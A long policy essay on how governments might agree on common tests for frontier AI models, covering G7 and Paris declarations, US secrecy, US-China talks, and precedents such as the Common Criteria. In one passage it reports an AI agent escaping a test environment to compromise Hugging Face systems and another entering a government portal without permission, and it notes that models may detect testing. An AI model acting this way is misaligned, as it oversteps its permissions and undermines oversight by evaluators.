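On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Both were said to be exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Euronews. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) recounts that the order concerned use by foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the models down worldwide and without notice. President Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, was glad that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but WGAU Radio reported that he also called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction.

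Five days later, the leaders had lunch with 11 AI executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke first and called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and analyse models' capabilities and risks, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also proposed a US-led alliance, and that Canada supported the idea.

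The speakers didn't all describe the same forum. Altman proposed global standards, but his colleague Chris Lehane told reporters afterwards about a forum for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Macron spoke of a platform for "a couple of democracies". In their published remarks, none of them mentioned a particular test or the score a model would need.

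Lehane also hoped that common standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. The G7 was already discussing a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). A government might therefore accept American tests mainly to keep access to the models, whatever it thought of the tests.

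Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British company Synthesia, told POLITICO that standards would be "the most realistic to agree on" (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*). Common criteria can still be the harder kind of alignment, because it is much easier to agree that standards should exist than to choose them, and those at the lunch agreed only that standards should exist.

### What the leaders signed

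The leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, none of which mentions the Hiroshima process, according to Brookings. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Constantin found that the lunch produced no binding outcome.

In their declarations, the leaders did endorse common assessment methods for harm to children, though not for hacking or weapons. Bitter reports that they unanimously agreed to "common standards in assessments methodologies of artificial intelligence models". But the full sentence, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, comes from a call to protect children online, and the purpose of the standards is to evaluate the "impact on minors' safety". Children's safety is probably an easier place to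 start, because testing whether a chatbot upsets a child reveals no military secrets.

An article in *G7 France*, a publication for the summit, had made a more ambitious suggestion that the G7 countries accept each other's pre-deployment assessments of high-risk AI agents, a form of mutual recognition.

### From Canada's board to the Paris declaration

Macron planned a ministerial meeting for September to develop the platform. By then Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had suggested something more specific, a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The G20 group of large economies set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney once chaired it. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the proposed body with G7 counterparts and said it would evaluate models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says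 he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

A board that tests models itself would produce one score, which would avoid some of the disagreements among national laboratories. Governments would still have to decide what to do with that score, and to persuade developers and the US government to let an international body examine unreleased models. The Financial Stability Board is a less demanding precedent, since its members are not legally bound to follow its recommendations.

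The G7's digital ministers, including the American representative, met online on 20 October. The French chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). It recommended using the work of existing bodies, including the Network of government institutes and the international standards organisations. The ministers left open the option of a new high-level group to connect the four G7 channels that now deal with AI security, which are split among digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy officials.

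Three weeks later Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting declaration, set out in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), refers to "the absolute necessity of implementing rigorous evaluation standards". Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The framework would focus on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include test tools and results.

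Six governments signed on the day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which noted that the text was still open for endorsement. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine:

| Listed on 9 November | Added by 10 November | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone | United States, China |

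*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the common framework, but Google and Meta did not. The US government also stayed out, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

The declaration goes further towards common evaluation criteria than anything the G7 leaders adopted in Évian. It could produce shared test methods, and the standard format would make results easier to compare. But CeSIA, the French centre that compared the Hiroshima questionnaire with EU law, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. It also sets no deadline and assigns nobody to do the drafting, and the same gaps probably contributed to the failure of the thresholds promised in Seoul. Developers must follow safety standards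 "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each government can keep its own standards, though "recognized" would also allow it to accept another country's.

### Enforcement makes ownership matter more

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, argues in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and compliance is compulsory. Otherwise, he thinks, the companies would get a uniform market and governments would only appear to act.

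Wheeler's main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with them, so countries have a strong reason to comply even though FATF can't fine them. A G7 forum could similarly try to keep models that fail its tests out of members' markets.

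The comparison with FATF is imperfect, because FATF judges countries' controls, while an AI forum would have to judge models and would need a pass mark. Wheeler's other precedent, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, sets one in its current rules, Basel III, which require a bank's core capital to equal at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Wheeler dates the committee to the 2008 crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974, and the crisis led to Basel III.

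Basel also shows that a common threshold doesn't guarantee a common measurement. A bank with 45 million euros of core capital is at the 4.5% minimum if its risk-weighted assets come to 1 billion. If another model puts the same assets at 900 million, its ratio is 5%. Large banks may calculate some risk weights with their own models, and in 2013 the committee found that different banks' models gave quite different results for the same test portfolio. AI laboratories have the same problem, because differences in prompts and scoring can change the results of the same test.

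Wheeler also differs from Altman on the purpose of enforcement. He wants standards for how companies behave in the market, such as whether they give smaller developers access to models and computing power. These aims are legitimate, but adding them would give governments more to disagree about than a hacking test alone would.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, was more worried about who would be in charge. He told POLITICO that a company can become "unassailable" in other countries "by owning the standards and enforcing them". He said American companies like to argue that they should set standards at home and then export them.

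Mensch competes with those companies, so his warning is self-interested, but the advantage he describes is real. Suppose a forum revises its test twice a year, and a company that helped write the new version needs one month to adapt its model, while a foreign rival that first sees the test on publication needs three. The insider then spends two months of the year adapting and the rival spends six, even if the test is fair.

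Wheeler's remedy makes Mensch's problem worse, because governments have more reason to fight over the contents of a standard that companies must meet to sell in the G7 than over a voluntary one that companies can ignore. Wheeler's first condition would help, since a body with many drafters is harder for one country's companies to control, but it would also slow the drafting, as the EU has found.

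### China's organisation and the talks with Washington

China is building a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Brookings. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI capability, which is attractive to the governments that complained in Geneva about their lack of influence and testing capacity.

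Experts who spoke anonymously at a discussion that Brookings reported on noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and described the organisation as more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. They were equally unsure what Pax Silica, a rival American initiative on supply chains, had to offer. The United States and 34 other countries signed the US-led *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* in June. The statement, which is on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, emphasises minerals, energy and chips.

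In July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative in Geneva that invites organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation skills and benchmarks. The invitation is broader than Hassabis's proposed "U.S.-led standards body", but somebody would still need to decide which of the shared tests to recognise. The experts thought that the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents.

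The United States and China have more similar views of AI risks than one would expect from their institutions. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that Chinese AI law includes the same broad categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) as the international safety reports. An official could therefore match the American and Chinese categories fairly easily.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but never arranged a second meeting after Trump returned to office. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that neither side had fully disclosed the agenda by late May, and that the presidents planned to meet again in September.

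Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Even if the protocol contained only security rules for the companies that hold the models, governments can't protect every model equally well, and they would have to test what each can do to decide which need the most protection. The talks could therefore lead indirectly to common evaluation.

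Bessent also said that the United States would put its "best practices" and "values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The Fudan researchers see this as a plan to compete over norms. They work at a Chinese university and are sympathetic to Beijing's position, but Bessent's words, taken at face value, support their interpretation. He will have difficulty persuading China that an American test is neutral if he also hopes to export American values.

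### Early access and secret criteria in the United States

The United States also has a practical problem in leading a standards forum, because it makes some of its own decisions about frontier models in secret. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval.

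According to Brookings, the order doesn't directly mention testing. The only evaluative purpose it gives for the 30 days is to decide whether the model counts as a covered model. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST has only a consultative role.

NIST's testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), has separate agreements to evaluate models before deployment. It made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In August, Brookings said it was unclear whether the order's access scheme would feed into these evaluations or run alongside them.

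The American government could share the results with its allies in several forms:

| What it shares | What the ally could do with it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The designation | Take extra care with the model | The process is classified |
| The scores | Compare them with its own threshold | The ally needs to know how the testers got them |
| The test | Run it on other models | Questions about weapons could leak |
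| Access to the model | Run its own test | Washington can withdraw access |

The first form is the simplest, but the ally learns only the result. If the criteria are secret too, the ally can't tell whether the United States designated a model because of its hacking skills or its knowledge of biology, or how narrowly it qualified. By contrast, the EU's threshold for its most advanced group of models is a published amount of computation, which another country could copy immediately.

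Two governments can share scores and tests when both want to. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. They did this through voluntary agreements with the developers, without a classified process. Under the Canadian institute's advice on disclosure, trusted governments could also exchange details that the public doesn't see.

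An ally might also have little time to repeat the tests. If the American testers used 20 of the 30 days, it would have ten left before release, assuming it got the model at all. The order of 12 June is a bad sign, because a foreign laboratory that depends on American permission can lose access to a model in the middle of a test. The companies that signed the Paris declaration promised to support independent evaluators, but only "as appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, and they would still have to obey a government order.

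### Two countries choose a test

Even without suspicion and secrecy, countries can fail to adopt a common test that would benefit them all. The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied the international rules for radio, telecommunications and satellite images in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Countries often agreed that some common rule was better than none, but each preferred the rule that suited it best. Krasner found that power explained the choice of rule better than efficiency did.

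In a hypothetical example, Countries A and B each have a test for frontier models. The country whose test becomes the common one gains more, because its laboratories already know how to run it and its companies already know how to pass it. The numbers below represent each country's overall benefit.

| Arrangement | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use A's tests | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both use B's tests | 1 | 4 | 5 |
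| Each keeps its own tests, with a mapping | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Each keeps its own tests, with no mapping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either common test produces a total of 5, while the mapping produces only 4. But each country would rather have 2 from the mapping than 1 from the other's tests. Each can refuse the other's proposal, so they settle on the mapping.

The mapping also changes what happens when talks fail. Without it, a country that refuses the other's tests gets nothing, so B would accept A's tests for 1 point. Once the mapping exists, B can refuse and still get 2 points. Progress on interoperability may therefore make common criteria harder to agree on, because it increases what countries get if they don't agree.

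A and B could do better by splitting the work. If they used A's tests for hacking and B's for biological weapons, and the two subjects mattered equally, each would average 2.5 points. They could also use A's tests for everything and have A compensate B, perhaps with reliable access to A's models. Compensation worth 1.5 points would again leave each country with 2.5. The "trusted partners" scheme could work this way.

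The compensation works only if A keeps its promise to provide it. B would have to retrain its testers and rewrite its rules first, and A could then cut off access to the models, leaving B with 1 point and no working test of its own. After what happened in June, European governments have good reason to worry about this. Splitting the subjects is safer because each country depends on the other's tests. This is perhaps why the Network's members have taken turns leading parts of their joint exercises.

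Krasner also described how a strong country can get its way without offering compensation, by deciding who takes part, making the first move, or changing what others gain by refusing. Hassabis's forum would leave out China, and the Network built its first guidance on an American draft. Suppose A threatened to withhold its models from any country that rejected its tests, and losing them would take 1.5 points from B. B's benefit from the mapping would fall from 2 points to 0.5, so B would accept A's tests, which give it 1 point. Washington said it suspended Anthropic's models for national security reasons, and nobody has shown that it wanted to influence talks about standards, but the allies now know that it could use a suspension that way.

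James Fearon, another political scientist, argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that when countries expect to deal with each other for many years, an agreement becomes harder to reach, even though it is easier to enforce. Each country has more to lose by cheating, but if the terms will last for decades, it also has more reason to hold out for better ones.

Suppose that A and B have no mapping between their tests, so a year without agreement brings them nothing. B can accept A's tests now, which are worth 1 point a year to B, or hold out for a year in the hope that A adopts B's tests, which are worth 4 points a year to B. Over two years, accepting brings B 2 points. Holding out brings 4 if A gives way and 1 if B does, so it is the better choice only if the chance that A gives way is more than one in three. Over ten years, accepting brings 10 points and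 holding out brings either 36 or 9, so a chance of about 4% is enough.

If a mapping exists, B doesn't need patience to hold out, because it gets 2 points a year while it waits and only 1 if it gives in.

This suggests that governments should agree to use tests for a short, fixed period. AI tests quickly stop being useful, so a country that loses the argument this year could win it two years later. The institution that writes the tests will last longer, which may be why the executives and leaders at Évian said more about who would lead a forum than about what it would test.

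The model assumes that each country wants others to use its tests, which isn't always true. A government that shares a test for dangerous hacking may reveal what its own experts know, and one that promotes a compulsory test abroad will find it awkward to keep testing voluntary at home. If these drawbacks reduced A's benefit from a common test from 4 to 1.5, A would prefer the mapping even to its own tests. The American order fits this fairly well, since a country that classifies its selection process and rules out licensing doesn't seem eager for others to adopt its pass mark, despite what Bessent said about American values.

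### When both sides share the danger

The payoffs also leave out the harm done if a dangerous model gets through. Suppose A's test identifies a model as a serious hacking risk but B's test misses it. B allows the model to be sold, and criminals there use it to attack hospitals in both countries. If such failures lowered each country's payoff by an average of 1.5 points, the mapping would be worth only 0.5 to each. A common test that prevented them would still be worth 4 to one country and 1 to the other. Both countries would then prefer either common test to the mapping, and would only have to agree on which one to use.

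However, the country that gives up its own tests loses 1 point compared with the mapping, so it benefits only if the common test reduces its expected losses by more than 1. If the common test only reduces them from 1.5 to 0.6, the country ends up with 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 under the mapping. Governments won't and shouldn't accept a common test that misses the same danger everywhere.

Two incidents in 2026 made the danger easier to imagine. An OpenAI agent broke out of a controlled test environment and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, and another got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal without permission. In September, more than 20 countries, including Singapore, backed a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, according to *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026).

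Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, argued that month that countries can regulate AI differently and still agree on a few practical matters, "so that competition does not become recklessness". He wanted credible evaluations and more consistency in what they measure, particularly for hacking, biological research and models that act on their own. He also wanted countries to agree on when a model needs extra safeguards, for example after it crosses an important capability threshold. He said they should share information about serious incidents and keep talking even when they compete intensely.

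Tan presented this as modest, but agreeing on when safeguards should begin means agreeing on thresholds, the fifth of the six steps described at the start. That is more than the Paris signatories promised, though it would still leave governments free to write their own rules on everything else.

Singapore can make this argument more easily than the United States or China because it has no leading frontier developer to protect. Tan wants it to be a place where companies from many countries test and use AI, much as it became an international financial centre. If both American and Chinese companies want to operate there, Singapore gains more from having a single test than it loses by not having written it. The United States and China, which would have to make concessions, have not endorsed Tan's proposal.

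The US and China do share a danger from non-state actors. Bessent's protocol is meant to keep models away from them, and the Fudan researchers likewise consider terrorists and criminal networks a threat to both countries. A joint test of whether models can help with biological weapons seems the most realistic place to start, since both governments have renounced such weapons by treaty. A joint test for hacking would be much harder to agree on. A model that is useful to criminals is also useful to spies, so each side would learn from a joint test how good the other's models are at breaking into its computers.

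Some governments have responded to the danger since June. Britain and Japan endorsed the Paris declaration within a day, and Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Unlike the G7, the G20 includes both the United States and China.

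## Shared test criteria in computer security and chemicals

Governments have agreed on common tests for other products. The Common Criteria is an international standard for checking the security of computer products, and 36 countries accept its certificates. An older system, the Mutual Acceptance of Data, lets 45 countries rely on each other's safety studies of chemicals.

### From the Orange Book to a single standard

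The US National Security Agency wrote the first security criteria in the early 1980s, in what became known as the Orange Book. It sorted computer systems into classes, with A1 as the most demanding. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that only American companies could apply for an evaluation, so other countries wrote their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain developed a joint set, which the European Commission published in 1991, and Canada followed in 1993. A company that sold to governments on both sides of the Atlantic had to put the same product through two evaluations.

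The NIST bulletin *Common Criteria* (1998) describes how the seven organisations responsible for the American, Canadian and European criteria began to merge them in June 1993. The organisations finished a first version in January 1996, tried it on real products, rewrote it extensively and completed the second version in April 1998. That October, Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed to recognise each other's certificates, according to Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998).

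A rough mapping between the three schemes came first. In April 1996 NIST advised American buyers with modest security needs that they could use products from the lower levels of any of the three, though it admitted that full equivalence was hard to establish. In the previous section's bargaining example, a similar mapping made a common test harder to agree on, because each side could manage without one. The 1996 mapping did not have that effect, probably because it covered only the lowest useful level and companies still paid twice for evaluation at higher levels.

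The drafters also made it easier to give up the old criteria. They designed the new levels so that the evaluations countries had already paid for would stay relevant, with levels 2 to 7 roughly matching the Orange Book's classes C2 to A1.

### Profiles, levels and laboratories

The standard contains one catalogue of security functions, such as identifying users, and another of ways to check that a product performs them. A protection profile, not the standard itself, sets the requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, by selecting from both catalogues. A group of banks, for example, could write a profile for the software they all need.

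A manufacturer then writes a security target, in which it states what its product does and may claim that the product meets a profile. An accredited, independent laboratory tests the product and its documents against that target. Finally, a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The seven evaluation assurance levels describe how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product, not how secure it is. A firewall that passes at level 4 with three claimed functions may protect a network less well than one that passes at level 2 with ten.

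AI testing could use a similar scale. The Network's guidance sets no minimum effort for bringing out a model's abilities. If governments agreed on a few standard levels of effort, a laboratory could report that it had found no dangerous ability when testing at level 3, and another government would know roughly how far to trust that result.

A certificate confirms that a product does what its maker claims, and each buyer decides whether that is enough. In the United States, a product generally needs a certificate against an American-approved profile before agencies can buy it for national security systems, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of how these evaluations fail. Canada's government recommends certified products but does not require them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* adds that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

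### Why members now recognise less

Until 2014 members recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. They now have to recognise them only up to level 2, unless the product meets a collaborative protection profile, which an international group of experts writes and the members endorse. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* includes a Dutch device that lets data flow in only one direction. In 2023 the Dutch authorities certified it at level 7, the highest, but other members have to recognise that certificate only up to level 2.

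Members narrowed the arrangement partly because the higher levels depended on judgement. Lipner writes that laboratories worked through extensive design documents, and national agencies often had to issue interpretations of the rules. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) predicted that collaborative profiles would help members achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". All members supported the profiles, but two objected to the level 2 limit.

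The members had also begun to doubt that the detailed examinations worked. Independent researchers who looked for flaws in commercial software found that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. The members eventually concluded that the examinations brought no benefit, and turned to narrow lists of security features with a test for each. In 2014 the American authorities said that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost.

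This made results easier to compare, but each result now covers less. Some European countries still recognise higher levels among themselves, which suggests that close partners can share tests that involve more judgement.

### Who takes part

The Common Criteria Portal lists 18 members that issue certificates and 18 that only accept them. The second group includes Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Pakistan, which can use the results without paying for a national scheme. This somewhat helps a country like Country C in the earlier example, which had no laboratory, though it would still rely on tests that others had designed. Eight of the ten members of the AI Network belong to the arrangement, all except Kenya and the EU, which isn't a member in its own right.

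China and Russia are not members, but Chinese companies can still obtain certificates. Huawei has had databases and storage software certified through Spain and the Netherlands. The certificates don't require other members to buy from Huawei, and US law has barred federal agencies from buying its telecommunications equipment since 2019.

Britain, one of the founders, stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*, Britain's cybersecurity agency thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant, and few British companies or customers wanted it. Britain still accepts certificates from abroad. New Zealand made the same change in 2021.

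### Paperclips and paperwork

Companies have long complained that an evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take so long that the product is out of date by the time it finishes. They also say that laboratories spend more time on documents than on the product.

Some certified products have had serious flaws. *SoK* describes how attackers defeated a certified PIN-entry device for payment cards by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. In the ROCA case of 2017, researchers found that certain smart-card chips generated weak secret keys. The manufacturer had claimed a standard method in its security target but used its own unpublished one, which the laboratory had approved.

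A certificate can also rest on unrealistic assumptions. Microsoft obtained certificates for versions of Windows on the assumption that every computer Windows communicated with was under the same management and followed the same security rules. That assumption excludes most computers connected to the internet.

Defenders can reply that no test finds every flaw, and that independently checked claims are better than unchecked ones. The switch to narrower tests also addresses much of the complaint about paperwork. But these tests still miss attacks that nobody thought of when writing the profile, such as the paperclip attack. Governments that adopt a common AI test will face the same problem when users find a way round a model's safeguards that the test didn't cover.

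### Accepting each other's chemical data

In 1981, OECD members agreed on the Mutual Acceptance of Data, a rule that covers safety studies other than trials on people. The OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) explains that if a laboratory in one country follows the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, the other governments must accept the data.

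The guidelines describe how to carry out each type of test, while the principles cover how a laboratory plans, records and stores its work so that inspectors can check it. In 1989 the members added a framework for recognising each other's checks on laboratories. They opened the system to non-members in 1997, and the OECD lists seven that participate fully alongside its 38 members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

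The obligation covers only the data, so countries can draw different conclusions from the same study. In a simplified example, a study finds that a pesticide does rats no harm at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Country A divides this by 100 to protect people, which gives a daily limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. Country B is more cautious and divides by 1,000, for a limit of 0.01. If people would take in 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day, A allows the pesticide and B doesn't, though both accept the study.

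Real limits differ by as much. EU law allows 0.1 micrograms of any single pesticide in a litre of drinking water, while the American limit for the weedkiller atrazine is 3 micrograms, 30 times as high.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that all of the OECD's work on chemical safety, including shared assessments, saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. However, the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* credits the whole amount to the acceptance of data. An earlier estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was €177 million a year. The system also spares many animals, because companies don't have to repeat a study for each country.

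### Shared methods with national thresholds

Both systems let countries share test methods without a common rule on what to do with the results.

| | Common Criteria | Mutual Acceptance of Data |
|---|---|---|
| What members share | Catalogues of requirements, a method of evaluation and some profiles | Test guidelines and laboratory practice |
| Who checks the laboratories | A government body that reviews each evaluation | National inspectors |
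| What members accept | The certificate | The data |
| What each decides alone | Which products need a certificate, and against which profile | How much risk is acceptable |

The collaborative profiles go a little further. A product must meet every requirement in the profile to pass, which is in effect a common pass mark, but each government still decides whether a product that fails may be sold.

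In Geneva, Qinghua Lu proposed much the same division for AI. Under this proposal, countries A and B would agree on what a model can do, even if they restricted it at different scores, and either could change its own threshold without reopening the agreement.

This works best when each country bears the consequences of its own choice. If B allows more pesticide in its water, its own people drink most of it, but if B allows a model that is good at hacking, criminals there can attack hospitals in A. Governments have gone beyond shared data for some chemicals that cause harm across borders, agreeing in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out substances that damage the ozone layer. The most dangerous AI abilities are more like those substances than like atrazine, so shared methods alone may not be enough for them.

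### How far the precedents apply to AI

| | Chemicals | Computer products | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The substance stays the same | Changes with each update | Changes with updates, prompts and tools |
| Agreement on the danger | Broad | Fairly broad for each type of product | Broad for biological weapons, weaker elsewhere |
| Competent laboratories | Many | Licensed laboratories under 18 national schemes | A few public institutes and private evaluators |
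| Useful life of a test | Often decades | Several years | Often months |
| Military value | Low for most substances | High for some products | High for hacking and weapons |

The most important difference is probably stability. A careful 1990 study of a pesticide is still evidence about that pesticide today. Common Criteria certificates cover one version of a product and normally expire after five years, which is already a compromise. An AI model is even less stable, and it may detect that it is being tested.

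Common Criteria profiles also take a long time to write. The experts for printers and copiers released a first draft in September 2021 and published the finished profile in October 2022. By comparison, Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in six months of 2026. But governments could copy how the standard keeps its slow-changing catalogues separate from the profiles, which experts can replace one at a time. For AI, governments could agree on lasting rules for prompts, scoring and the tester's effort, and change the questions several times a year.

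The shortage of laboratories matters less than it seems, because there are few frontier models to test. Belfield (2024) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 companies. A few good laboratories could test these companies' models if the developers gave them access and other governments trusted the results.

Governments find it harder to agree on shared tests for technology with military value. Members of the Common Criteria leave the details of encryption to national standards, and evaluations at level 5 and above tend to involve the host government's own security requirements. The tests they share are mainly for ordinary commercial products. In AI, governments most want common tests for hacking and weapons, which are also the areas where they have the most to keep secret.

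Belfield uses nuclear energy as a precedent, since countries accept international inspections of it. He proposes a similar agency for AI, and would let only countries that met its standards import the most advanced chips. The supply of these chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear equipment. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the nuclear control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

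The plan assumes that frontier models will continue to need enormous computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that the nuclear system took decades to build. Inspectors can measure uranium or count chips without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. The nuclear precedent is therefore more useful for monitoring who builds advanced AI than for setting a pass mark for it.

### Lessons from nanomaterials and telegraphs

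Faveri and colleagues studied four other precedents: nanomaterials, environmental maps, telecommunications and the internet. They conclude that AI rules should be adaptable, that governments should settle definitions and measurements early, and that countries should be able to verify each other's compliance. They also want engineers and regulators to work together.

Nanomaterial testing is the closest of the four to AI testing. In 2011 the European Commission recommended treating a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres. But laboratories had no validated way to check this, and they classified identical materials differently. The EU-funded NanoDefine project then assessed more than 40 techniques, wrote 23 standard procedures and built software to help laboratories choose among the techniques.

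The choice of technique can easily reverse the result. Suppose 60 of every 100 particles in a powder are 50 nanometres wide and the other 40 are 500 nanometres wide. By number, 60% of the particles are small enough, so the powder is a nanomaterial. But a particle ten times as wide weighs about a thousand times as much, so the small ones make up only about 0.15% of the weight. A laboratory that weighed the particles without converting the result to particle numbers would conclude that the powder is not a nanomaterial.

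Faveri and colleagues use this case to argue for early standards, but it supports a narrower point, that a threshold is of little use until laboratories can test for it. The EU had its definition early, and its problems came from the lack of test methods. The shorter article *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) obscures this by describing NanoDefine as an attempt to develop a common definition, although one already existed.

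Their argument about telegraphs is weaker. In the article, they credit the International Telegraph Convention of 1865 with setting common standards "before incompatible systems became entrenched". But according to the longer report, countries had already built incompatible systems, and clerks had to copy messages by hand and resend them at the border. The convention is better evidence that countries can connect systems after they have diverged. It also dealt with technical interoperability, which didn't require countries to agree on which telegrams were dangerous.

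Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in August 1914, which showed how a country could suffer by depending on a network it didn't control. America's allies learned a similar lesson in June 2026, when they lost access to two of Anthropic's AI models.

The case for adaptable rules is stronger. Under a 2007 law called INSPIRE, EU countries had to publish their environmental maps in common formats. By 2023 more than 95% of the required data was available online, but a Commission evaluation had found that 35% of the data on rivers and lakes was out of date. The formats also suited fixed maps better than data from live sensors. Greece and Italy each ran one system for the EU and another for its own use.

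Faveri and colleagues attribute the success of the internet's basic protocols partly to engineers who worked by trial and error. They give at least as much weight to the US government, which adopted the protocols and used its purchasing power to support them. Purchasing rules also helped the Orange Book. After the United States told agencies with national security information to use class C2 systems by 1992, completed evaluations rose from 4 in 1991 to 17 in 1994, according to Lipner's figures.

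Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are mostly European and North American and simplify long histories. They don't include the Common Criteria or the Mutual Acceptance of Data. The history of the Common Criteria gives some reason to doubt their warning that the time for common AI frameworks may be running out. The security agencies began to merge their criteria about a decade after the Orange Book appeared, when several incompatible schemes were already in use. By then, the cost of evaluating products twice gave them a reason to agree, which they had lacked at the start.
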